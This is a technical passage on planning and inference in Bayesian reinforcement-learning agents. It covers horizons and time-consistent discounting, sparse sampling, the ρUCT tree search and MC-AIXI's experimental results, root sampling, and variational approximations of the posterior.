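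They reason that in many environments an agent needs little planning to do well once it knows how the environment works. Random actions supply the knowledge that an agent planning only a few steps ahead would not seek. They are a crude substitute for planned exploration, though. One random choice is enough to test the second machine, but random actions rarely produce a long sequence that has to be exactly right. With two equally likely actions, an agent completes the six steps to the large reward in Lamont and colleagues' environment in one attempt out of 64. If the reward took 20 steps, it would succeed in about one attempt out of a million. Random exploration also continues after the agent has nothing left to learn, and it ignores danger.

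### A horizon that moves with the agent

An agent with a fixed lifetime plans up to the same final cycle throughout, so its horizon shrinks as it gets older. An agent with a constant horizon looks $h$ cycles ahead, so the end of its plan moves forward every cycle. This changes its goal slightly each time, and it may abandon a plan even when everything has happened as expected. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes it to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

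*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent with a constant horizon never collects any reward. The agent can collect only once, in any cycle it chooses. The reward is 1/2 in the first cycle, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. With a horizon of two, the agent considers only the current reward and the next one, and gives them equal weight. In the first cycle it decides to wait and collect 2/3. In the second cycle it can see the 3/4, so it waits again. It makes the same choice in every later cycle, always planning to collect in the next one.

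The earlier example of an ever-growing reward had no best policy because the agent looked infinitely far ahead without discounting. Here every plan is finite and includes collecting the reward, but the agent never carries out that part.

Discounting also solves this problem, even with a horizon of two. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent waits until the third cycle, compares a reward of 0.75 now with $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ in the next cycle, and takes the 0.75. The agent would wait forever only if the reward kept growing by at least 11% per cycle, which a bounded reward cannot do.

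Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which ways of weighting rewards keep plans stable. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent gives in cycle $k$ to a reward in cycle $t$. Its plans are time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

As the agent gets older, it may scale all the weights together, but it must not change the ratio between any two of them. A fixed lifetime satisfies this condition. A constant horizon of two breaks it, because the agent gives the third cycle's reward a weight of 0 in the first cycle and 1 in the second. If the weight depends only on how far away the reward is, the condition holds only for geometric discounting, where the weight shrinks by the same factor with each cycle of delay. Robert Strotz proved a version of this in 1955.

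An agent that cuts off a geometric discount after $h$ cycles no longer satisfies the condition exactly. Lattimore and Hutter also bound the resulting harm by adding up how much the weights change from one cycle to the next. For this agent, the bound is at most twice the share $\gamma^h$. The harm is therefore small when $h$ is large enough, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ that again means hundreds of cycles.

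In practice the harm may be much smaller. Lamont and colleagues tested geometric discounting with a search horizon of ten and counted how often the agent departed from the action it had previously planned to take next. They found no departures at any discount factor from 0.1 to 1. The cut-off did distort the later part of some plans. The agent sometimes planned to take small rewards after reaching the first large one, because the second large one lay beyond the horizon. This did no harm when the agent replanned before it got that far.

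They also tested hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Economists often use it to explain why people reverse their plans, such as when they prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but 30 days later take the \$100 at once. At one setting, the agent planned in every cycle to take the small reward once more and then start working towards the large one. It did this 200 times and ended with a total reward of 792 instead of 33,000.

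A fixed lifetime avoids such reversals, but someone has to choose its length. Hutter illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and receives a reward of 1 for each day off. If it lives for $m$ days, its best plan is to work for $s$ days and then rest for $s^2$, where

$$s + s^2 = m$$

With a lifetime of $m = 110$ days, the agent works for 10 days and rests for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. With $m = 10{,}100$, it works for 100 days before its first day off. As the lifetime grows, the holiday starts later, and in the limit of an infinite lifetime the agent works forever and never gets a holiday.

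A constant horizon of 110 days would work well here. After ten days of work, the agent has earned 100 days off. Its window now ends ten days later than it did at the start, so if it works one more day, it can take the other 109 days of the window off. It therefore works an eleventh day, which it had not originally planned to do. It has now earned 121 days off, more than fit in the window, so it stops working. The moving horizon delays the holiday by only one day.

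Hutter also considers horizons that grow with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than the next $k$ years. Giving the reward in cycle $t$ a weight of $1/t^2$ can produce such a horizon. Because these weights don't depend on the agent's age, its plans stay consistent, but any fixed cut-off eventually becomes too short. To cover 99% of the remaining weight, the agent has to look ahead about 99 times its current age, or 99,000 cycles at age 1,000.

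An agent that knows its plans will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game and look for a policy from which no single player would gain by deviating. They prove that one always exists. In the example with the growing reward and a horizon of two, there are two such policies, one that collects in every odd cycle and one that collects in every even cycle. Under the even-cycle policy, the agent waits once and then takes 2/3, because it expects that if it waited again, it would also wait in the third cycle. But to choose such a policy, the agent has to work out what it will do in later cycles, when its window extends beyond the present one, and this uses some of the computation that the short horizon was meant to save. The agent also needs a way to choose among these policies when there are several, since they may give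 different rewards.

Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that serious reversals seem rare, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

### Long plans and inaccurate models

If the model is inaccurate, a longer horizon can have disadvantages beyond the computation it requires, because an agent that looks further ahead relies on more predictions.

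Veness and colleagues bound the effect for an agent with context trees. Let $v_\xi$ be the value that the agent computes for a policy over $h$ cycles, and $v_\mu$ the true value. If the trees can represent the environment, the expected squared error, summed over a lifetime of $b$ cycles, satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}\big[(v_\xi - v_\mu)^2\big] \;\le\; 2h^3 r_{\max}^2\, C_b$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $C_b$ depends on the size of the true trees and grows only with the logarithm of $b$. Two of the three factors of $h$ reflect the size of the total reward, which can reach $h\,r_{\max}$. The third appears because an error in predicting one cycle can affect up to $h$ successive plans. Measured against the square of the largest possible total, the bound therefore grows only in proportion to $h$.

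Doubling the horizon makes the bound eight times as large, so the agent needs somewhat more than eight times as much experience to bring the guaranteed average error back to its old level. The bound is an upper limit, so real errors may grow more slowly and may not lead to worse actions.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested whether a shorter horizon can lead to better actions even when computing time is no concern. They generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and two actions, and evaluated every policy with a discount factor of 0.99. The planner had to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. It then computed the exact best policy for the estimated model, using planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. A planning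 discount factor of $\gamma$ acts like a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ cycles, so a lower factor corresponds to a shorter horizon. They repeated this with 1,000 separate data sets for each process and each number of runs.

On average, the best discount factor for planning was about 0.4 to 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two or three cycles. Planning with the true discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 100 cycles, gave worse results even though the computation was exact. The best discount factor rose as the planner received more data.

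Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in the data. If $\gamma = 0$, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the estimated transitions cannot affect its choice. As $\gamma$ increases, more policies could be the best one, depending on the transitions. With known rewards, ten states and two actions, the number of such policies grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible. The planner then has more opportunities to choose a policy that looks good only because of a chance pattern in its data.

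They prove a bound that shows both sides of the trade-off. If the planner knows the rewards and has $n$ samples of each combination of state and action, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)}\,r_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $\gamma_{\text{true}}$ is the discount factor of the task and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at the planning discount $\gamma$. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{true}}$. The second is the cost of the inaccurate model, which rises with $\gamma$ and falls with more data. The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. For processes like those in the experiment and $\gamma = 0.99$, the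 planner would need more than 200,000 samples of every combination before the second term fell below the largest loss possible.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in RockSample, a larger problem in which a robot searches for valuable rocks whose quality it cannot see directly. This time the planner had an accurate model but could examine only a sample of possible futures. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 samples per decision, the planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. A deeper search spreads the same number of samples over more branches, so its estimates are less reliable.

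These results do not carry over directly to an exact Bayesian agent. The planner in the first experiment treats its estimated model as true, while a Bayesian agent averages over every model in its class. The policy planned over the longest horizon has, by definition, the highest expected reward under the agent's own probabilities, so a shorter horizon cannot improve on it. A shorter horizon can help if the class leaves out the true environment, if the prior is misleading or if the search is only approximate. At least one of these conditions usually applies to an agent that someone can run.

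Recent work with learned models supports this. *HaM-World* (2026) varied a planner's horizon on four control tasks, and the best horizon for each was between 6 and 14 steps. Increasing the horizon from the usual 6 steps to 20 made planning take 3.2 to 4.6 times as long and reduced performance on three of the tasks by 8.8% to 85.8%. Such planners can use short horizons partly because they make a new plan after every real observation, so prediction errors do not build up from one plan to the next.

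Accurate predictions of the next step do not guarantee good long plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals, possibly because a more accurate model made the planner commit to extreme actions. But the versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and three versions are too few to identify the cause.

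A designer can instead choose the horizon by testing the resulting policies. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two and evaluated the policy on a model estimated from the third, rotating the parts. The discount factor they selected this way performed almost as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data. The method has its own bias, because a model estimated from little data can look less random than the real environment, which may make short-sighted policies seem better than they are.

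## Sampling the search tree, and what the agent MC-AIXI achieved

An exact search has to consider every percept that could follow each action. In Pacman, even a horizon of four gives $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ futures. An agent can instead sample futures at random and average their rewards, so that the amount of computation no longer depends on how many percepts are possible. But this average only estimates the exact value, and the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

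### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe a planner that needs only a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. To choose an action, the planner does the following:

1. It tries every action $C$ times from the current state.
2. It tries every action $C$ times from each resulting state, and continues in this way to a depth of $h$ cycles.
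3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up. At each state, it averages over the $C$ results of each action and keeps the highest average.

This method is expectimax with each sum over percepts replaced by an average over samples. With $C$ samples per action and a horizon of $h$ steps, the tree has $(|A|C)^h$ leaves, regardless of how many states the environment has. A history-based agent can use the same method by treating histories as states and sampling percepts from its mixture. In Pacman, taking ten samples per action would reduce the four-step tree to $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, leaves.

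Ten samples are far too few to estimate the probabilities of 65,536 different observations. But the planner needs only the average value of what follows an action, which takes far fewer samples to estimate. The errors also stay under control as the tree gets deeper. Suppose that sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each state, and that the estimates one level down are wrong by at most $\alpha_n$. The estimates at the current level are then wrong by at most

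$$\alpha_{n+1} = \gamma(\lambda + \alpha_n)$$

Discounting therefore shrinks the errors that each level inherits from the level below.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Kearns and colleagues prove that the planner loses at most $\varepsilon$ in expected discounted reward when

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}{4}, \qquad h = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\lambda(1-\gamma))}{\ln\gamma} \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2h\ln\frac{|A|h}{\lambda^2(1-\gamma)^2} + \ln\frac1\lambda\right)$$

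These formulas do not depend on the number of states, but the values they give are enormous. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss of at most 10% of the largest possible value, the horizon is 79, $C$ is about 55 billion, and the tree has about $10^{872}$ leaves. For the toy agent, which has only two percepts, an exact tree with a horizon of 22 and about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ leaves gives the same guarantee. Sampling saves work only when there are many more possible percepts than samples.

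The planner can take fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to about its square root, but the time still grows exponentially with the horizon. Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner with access only to a simulator can avoid this exponential growth, using an argument like the earlier one about a secret sequence of actions.

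### ρUCT, step by step

Sparse sampling samples an action that looks poor as often as one that looks good. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, a tree search that concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. Veness and colleagues adapted UCT to agents that plan from their history using a mixture of environment models. They called the result ρUCT, where ρ stands for the agent's model of the environment. MC-AIXI plans with ρUCT and learns with context tree weighting.

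ρUCT builds its tree from one simulated future at a time. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the mixture supplies a percept. Each node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and the average reward they went on to collect. A simulation has four phases:

1. Selection: the agent starts at the present and moves down the tree. At a decision node it picks an action it has not tried there, or, if it has tried them all, the one with the highest score under the formula below. At a chance node it draws a percept at random from the mixture.
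2. Expansion: when the agent reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.
3. Simulation: from the new node, the agent chooses actions at random and keeps drawing percepts until it reaches the horizon. This part is also known as a rollout.
4. Backup: the agent goes back along its path and updates the count and the average reward at every node.

The score of action $a$ is

$$\frac{\bar V_a}{h\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

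where $\bar V_a$ is the average reward after $a$, $h$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, $n$ is the number of visits to the node, and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent chose $a$ there. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. A larger constant $c$ makes the search broader and shallower.

Suppose the toy agent has a horizon of two and $c = 1$, and has run ten simulations. In six of them it pressed first and collected seven coins in total. In the other four it waited first and collected four coins. Pressing has the higher average, but it scores $0.58 + 0.62 = 1.20$, while waiting scores $0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26$, so the agent waits first in the next simulation. If that simulation yields no coins, the score for waiting drops to 1.09 and the score for pressing rises to 1.22, so the agent presses first in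 the one after.

When its search time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward at the root. It can stop after any number of simulations, and more simulations usually improve the choice. The tree stays small because a percept gets a node only after a simulation has sampled it.

ρUCT backs up averages rather than the maximums used in expectimax. Early averages include many simulations with poor later actions, so they tend to be too low. They approach the right values only as the search concentrates on the better actions deeper in the tree.

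The agent must also learn within each simulation. After its two cycles in the earlier example, the toy agent assigns probability 0.644 to its button being live. If it then imagines pressing the button and getting a coin, that probability rises to 0.734, and the next imagined percept must be sampled using the new value. MC-AIXI therefore updates its context trees after every imagined percept and undoes the updates at the end of the simulation, either by reversing them, as described earlier, or by discarding temporary copies of the affected nodes.

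In Pacman, a percept takes 24 bits and the context depth is 96, so the agent updates 2,604 nodes for each imagined percept. With four percepts per simulation and 500 simulations per cycle, it makes about 5 million updates, and reversing them brings the total to about 10 million. This is a lot of work for one action, but far less than visiting every leaf of the exact tree.

### How long convergence can take

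As the number of simulations goes to infinity, ρUCT's estimates converge to the exact expectimax values, and the probability that it picks a suboptimal action goes to zero. Veness and colleagues derive this from a theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári, which applies because the agent's problem is a Markov decision process with histories as states. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so it does not specify how many simulations a given horizon requires.

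Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an environment in which UCT needs an astronomical number of simulations. The agent moves along a chain of $D$ steps and can stop at any point. Stopping immediately gives a reward of $1 - 1/D$, and each step lowers the reward for stopping by $1/D$, until it reaches zero just before the end. Completing all $D$ steps gives a reward of 1. With $D = 10$, the rewards for stopping are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0, and the reward for reaching the end is 1.

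Every simulation that stops early makes it look better to have stopped even earlier. UCT goes on only when the bonus for the neglected action outweighs this difference. Let $n_d$ be the number of simulations that have gone at least $d$ steps before any of them reaches the end. With UCT's usual bonus, where $c = \sqrt2$, these numbers must satisfy

$$n_{d-1} \ge \exp\!\left(\frac{n_d}{2D^2}\right)$$

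so once $n_d$ is large enough, each step back towards the start requires exponentially more simulations. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof. They show that the number of simulations is at least a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots))$, whose height grows in proportion to $D$.

If we apply their inequalities step by step, the lower bound on the number of simulations UCT needs jumps from 34,000 for a chain of 14 steps to about 460 million for 15. For 16 steps, the bound has more than 7,500 digits, although a full binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 leaves.

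An agent that stops immediately loses only $1/D$ in this environment. But if we halve all the rewards for stopping, it misses more than half of the available reward, and the argument still works with different constants.

Orseau and Munos prove a similar result for the search rule used by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successors. The number of simulations this rule needs grows doubly exponentially with $D$. The proof assumes that the program's neural network rates both actions equally at every step. A network that had learned to favour continuing along the chain could guide the search to the end much sooner.

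Coquelin and Munos also describe safer versions of UCT. One gives larger bonuses to actions near the root, and its worst-case loss grows exponentially with $D$ instead of as a tower of exponentials. However, it tries both actions at the root about equally often for a time exponential in $D$, even if everything after one of them is worthless, whereas ordinary UCT would soon abandon that action. UCT therefore relies on good long plans looking promising early on. Sparse sampling does not, but it has to search its whole tree even in easy cases.

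### The experiments with MC-AIXI

In 2010, Veness and colleagues published tests of MC-AIXI on nine tasks. The agent started each task with no knowledge of the rules and learned a model while taking some actions at random. The researchers then switched off the random actions and measured the agent's average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles.

Several of the tasks are small mazes. In the 1D maze, the agent moves between four cells in a row and always receives the same observation. Its observation never changes in the 4 × 4 grid either, and in the cheese maze it sees only the adjacent walls. The other tasks include two versions of the tiger problem and three games against a programmed opponent: tic-tac-toe, rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker, a poker game with three cards. The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

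The table shows the resources the agent used when it played optimally or nearly so. The last two columns compare the agent's average reward with that of a simpler planner, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Task | Horizon while learning | Cycles of experience | Simulations per cycle | Seconds per cycle | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
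| cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

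The times are for a workstation with eight processor cores. The tiger problem needs a lot of search but only moderate experience. Kuhn poker needs very little search, but the agent had to play for five million cycles before its model was good enough. It then earned about 1/18 of a chip per round, the most anyone can average against an opponent who plays the game-theoretically optimal strategy.

Veness and colleagues also compared MC-AIXI with two earlier learning agents. U-Tree uses statistical tests to group histories into states, and Active-LZ predicts with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI did at least as well as both on all eight tasks in the table. Active-LZ could not play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time, because it goes through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree spent so much time on its tests that it could not complete the longest runs.

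### How much the tree search contributed

One-step rollouts use the same model, horizon and number of simulations as ρUCT, but build no tree. In each simulation, the planner picks a first action and then acts at random up to the horizon. It then takes the first action with the highest average total reward. This method cannot estimate how well an action would work if followed by a good plan.

On most tasks, planning without a tree did almost as well as ρUCT. The exception was the extended tiger problem, where the agent starts seated. It can hear the tiger only while seated and can open a door only while standing, so it has to listen, stand up and then open the right door. If the planner simulates random actions after standing up, the agent may well open the wrong door and lose 100, so standing up looks like a mistake. The planner without a tree averaged −0.97, about what the agent would get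 by listening forever, while ρUCT averaged 3.97.

Veness and colleagues suggest that an accurate model matters more than multi-step planning in most of these tasks. The results are therefore better evidence for context tree weighting than for the tree search. They also note that computing an optimal policy for the standard test problems is not hard once the rules are known.

In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent has four actions and two percepts, so the exact search tree for a horizon of 12 has $8^{12}$ leaves, or about 69 billion. The agent needed only 500 simulations, but one-step rollouts did equally well, so the task did not require a good estimate for most of that tree.

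On a small tree, however, sampling can take more work than an exact search, as the tiger problem shows. Each of the three actions has two possible results. Listening produces one of two reports, and opening a door reveals either the gold or the tiger. An agent that knew this could search every possible future for a horizon of five with only $6^5 = 7{,}776$ leaves. MC-AIXI used 25,000 simulations, probably in part because rewards range from −100 to 10, so it takes many samples to estimate an average accurately. Sampling is valuable when the agent doesn't know which percepts are possible or when there are too many to list.

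### Pacman

The ninth task was the Pacman game described earlier. With a horizon of four and 500 simulations per cycle, MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts when they are vulnerable, after it eats a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its score increased with more experience and with more simulations. Nobody knew the best possible score, so the experiment does not show how close the agent came to optimal play.

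The corridor problem is unsurprising given how little the agent considered. Each cycle of Pacman adds 26 bits to the history, two for the action and 24 for the percept, so a context of 96 bits covers fewer than four past cycles. The agent also looked only four cycles ahead. In an empty corridor, everything within that range may look the same in both directions.

The Pacman results show that sampling can handle a huge number of possible percepts, but they don't show how the agent would handle long plans. Veness and colleagues chose one horizon for each task and varied the amount of experience and the number of simulations, so their results don't show how many more simulations a longer horizon would need. Each simulation takes time proportional to the horizon, but the total time would grow much faster if the number of simulations had to grow exponentially with the horizon.

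Veness and colleagues were optimistic about improving the agent in other ways. Simulations can run in parallel, and a prototype with four to eight cores gave promising results. In the cheese maze, the agent also did better when its rollouts imitated actions ρUCT had chosen before instead of random ones. Better rollouts help because most simulations leave the tree after a few steps and get the rest of their reward from the rollout.

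### Root sampling: one environment per simulation

MC-AIXI can update its model inside the search because context tree weighting makes each update fast. For many other models, a single Bayesian update takes too long to repeat thousands of times per decision. Root sampling avoids these updates by drawing one environment from the agent's posterior at the start of each simulation and using it to generate every percept in that simulation.

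This method still accounts for what the agent would learn within its imagined futures, because simulations reach a node more often when their environment fits the percepts leading to it. Suppose the toy agent runs 1,000 simulations after its first two cycles, and each begins with a press. The agent draws a live button in about 644 of them. About 615 simulations produce a coin, and the button is live in about 452 of those, or 73.4%, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives after an imagined coin.

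The method works only if the agent chooses its actions inside the tree without looking at the environment it has drawn. Otherwise some environments would reach a node more often for reasons unrelated to the percepts, and the proportions of environments at that node would no longer match the posterior. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this condition to prove that root sampling gives the correct probabilities.

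Root sampling comes from Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. Their planner, POMCP, is given a simulator of the environment but not the hidden state, so it draws a hidden state for each simulation. They tested it on problems including a version of Pacman with about $10^{56}$ states, and report that it can run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second. MC-AIXI ran about 2,400 per second on the tiger problem. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but it suggests how much time an agent saves by using a ready-made simulator instead of predicting with a mixture it learned.

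*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) applied the idea to an agent that sees the state but does not know the transition probabilities. Its algorithm, BAMCP, uses one randomly drawn set of transition probabilities for each simulation. It draws each probability only when the simulation needs it, so it can plan even in a grid with infinitely many cells.

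On four standard problems, BAMCP scored higher than every other method compared, with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. The difference was small on the easiest problem (387.6 against 386 for the next best) and larger on a 10 × 10 grid (32.7 against 21.8).

Guez and colleagues also tried merging branches of the tree that contain the same transitions in a different order and so lead to the same posterior. This improved the results only marginally. They attribute this to UCT's tendency to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths even without merging. Merging therefore helps a selective search less than an exact one.

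Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended POMCP to agents that know neither the hidden state nor the probabilities. This problem is the Bayes-adaptive POMDP described earlier, in which a hyperstate combines a hidden state with a table of counts. In the basic version of their planner, BA-POMCP, each simulation draws a hyperstate, copies its counts and updates the copy at each step. With root sampling, each simulation draws fixed probabilities from the counts at the start, so it doesn't need to copy the counts.

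One test of the planner used a simulated computer network, where an administrator can check or reboot one machine at a time and does not see which machines have failed. With $n$ machines there are $2^n$ hidden states, and a network of six requires 55,744 counts. The basic version needed more than four seconds for 1,000 simulations with about 200,000 counts. In the same experiment, versions that combined root sampling with other shortcuts handled up to 5 million counts within a five-second limit. On the tiger problem, root sampling made planning slightly slower, because the tables are so small that copying them takes almost no time.

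On the six-machine network, the largest gain came from a different shortcut, which was to use the average probabilities implied by the counts instead of drawing random probabilities from them. The averages are much faster to calculate. The planner of Ross and colleagues, which searches to a fixed depth, finished in reasonable time only when it looked one step ahead.

All these planners provably converge to the best policy for the agent's posterior, but again only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Root sampling makes each simulation faster but doesn't reduce how many the agent needs. It doesn't help with the chain of Coquelin and Munos, where the environment is known and deterministic, so there is nothing to infer.

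Root sampling also requires the agent to draw environments from the posterior for its real history. That is easy for the toy agent, which has only four combinations of button and mode. It is much harder when the posterior covers millions of counts and every possible path of hidden states. Katt and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 hyperstates instead of computing that posterior exactly.

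## Approximating the posterior

The planners in the last section all start from the agent's posterior, which can take too much computation to find exactly. An agent can instead use a simpler distribution, a sample of hypotheses, a window of recent history or a single environment drawn at random. Even approximate inference is NP-hard in general, so none of these methods works for every model, and each produces a different kind of error.

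### Variational inference

Variational inference turns updating into an optimisation problem. The agent chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The family that Biehl and colleagues use treats each hidden state as independent of the other states and of the parameters:

$$r(s_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid \phi) = r(\theta \mid \phi_\theta)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} r(s_k \mid \phi_k)$$

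The numbers $\phi$ specify the separate distributions. For the toy agent at $t = 30$, they include one probability for each of 30 modes, whereas the full posterior factor has one for each of 1.07 billion paths.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The agent cannot compute it directly, because it does not know the posterior. It can instead minimise the variational free energy:

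$$F(\phi) = \sum_{s_{0:t-1}}\int r(s_{0:t-1},\theta \mid \phi)\,\ln\frac{r(s_{0:t-1},\theta \mid \phi)}{p(e_{1:t-1}, s_{0:t-1},\theta \mid a_{1:t-1})}\,d\theta$$

$$= -\ln p(e_{1:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1}) + \mathrm{KL}\big[\,r(s_{0:t-1},\theta \mid \phi)\,\big\|\,p(s_{0:t-1},\theta \mid h_{<t})\,\big]$$

The first term of the second line contains the normalising constant, which required the sum over $|S|^t$ paths. That term does not depend on $\phi$, so the agent can minimise $F$ without knowing it. The first line also has a sum over paths, but the logarithm turns the model's product into a sum of terms, each involving at most two neighbouring states and the parameters. Because $r$ treats the states as independent, the agent can average each term separately.

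A common algorithm, coordinate ascent, works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for every factor of $r$.
2. Pick one factor and hold the others fixed. Average the logarithm of the model's joint probability over the other factors, exponentiate the result and rescale it to add up to 1. This is the best choice for that factor.
3. Go through all the factors repeatedly until the free energy stops falling.

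Biehl and colleagues estimate that each optimisation step takes on the order of $t^2$ operations, and mention experiments in which the number of steps also grew with time, at an unknown rate. In a chain of states, one pass through all the factors can take time proportional to $t$, because each update involves only the two neighbouring states, the percept and the parameters. Even at $t^2$, a history of 1,000 cycles requires about a million operations per optimisation step, compared with $2^{1000}$ paths.

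### What a product distribution misses

Biehl and colleagues warn that variational approximations tend to be overconfident, giving too little weight to values with low probability. This happens because the KL divergence is taken in the direction that penalises $r$ heavily for giving weight to combinations that are nearly impossible under the posterior, but only mildly for neglecting combinations that are possible under it.

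Suppose the toy agent waits three times and gets three coins, then presses the button and gets another. The machine was probably in the good mode before the press. It probably still is if the button is dead, but if the button is live, the press probably switched the machine to the bad mode and the last coin came by luck. The button's type and the current mode are therefore correlated, which a product distribution cannot represent. The table compares the exact posterior for these two variables with the product distribution that minimises the KL divergence.

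| Button | Current mode | Exact posterior | Best product distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| live | good | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| live | bad | 0.172 | 0.012 |
| dead | good | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| dead | bad | 0.028 | 0.058 |

The approximation makes the agent 93% sure of the good mode instead of the correct 80%, and 83% sure that the button is dead instead of 72%. It also leads to the wrong action. Pressing and waiting are equivalent if the button is dead, so only the two rows for a live button matter, and the bad mode is the more likely of the two in the exact posterior. The agent should press, which yields a coin with probability 0.674, compared with 0.644 for waiting. With the product distribution, it calculates 0.636 for pressing and 0.707 for waiting, so it waits.

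A better fit would not solve this, because the agent would still wait even if it multiplied the correct probabilities for each variable. It could use a richer family that models the whole path of modes jointly and treats it as independent only of the parameters. Each optimisation step would then use a forward and a backward pass, as in a hidden Markov model. But that family would still lose the correlation between mode and button that matters here.

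### Approximating predictions as well

So far the agent has approximated only the posterior factor. It can combine the result with the exact predictive factor:

$$p(e_{t:T}, s_{t:T} \mid a_{t:T}, s_{t-1}, \theta)\; r(s_{0:t-1}, \theta \mid \phi)$$

Future actions appear only in the predictive factor, so the agent can optimise once per cycle and use the result to evaluate every plan. It can also get the distribution of the latest hidden state without summing over the earlier ones. But predicting future percepts takes as much computation as before, because Biehl and colleagues still sum over $|S|^n$ sequences of future states to find the probability of a sequence of $n$ percepts.

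The alternative is to approximate the predictive factor too. Biehl's agent computes a separate posterior for each action sequence. It does this approximately by minimising one free energy per sequence, which covers past states, future states and future percepts together. If all the states are independent in the approximation, the toy agent at $t = 30$ with a horizon of ten needs 40 mode probabilities for each of its 1,024 plans, or 40,960 in total, compared with 1.07 billion entries in the predictive table. The number of optimisations still doubles with each cycle added to the horizon.

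A product distribution can make the agent nearly certain about things it has no evidence for. Suppose the toy agent, before its first cycle, considers waiting once. The good mode has probability 0.5 both before and after the wait, but the mode stays the same 90% of the time. The product distribution with the lowest free energy gives the good mode a probability of 0.75 at both times, or 0.25 at both, depending on where the optimisation starts. The agent then predicts a coin with probability 0.65 or 0.35 instead of 0.5. In the middle of a long plan of waiting, the probability of one mode rises to about 0.99. A family of distributions that lets each mode depend on the previous one would avoid this error because it contains the exact distribution.

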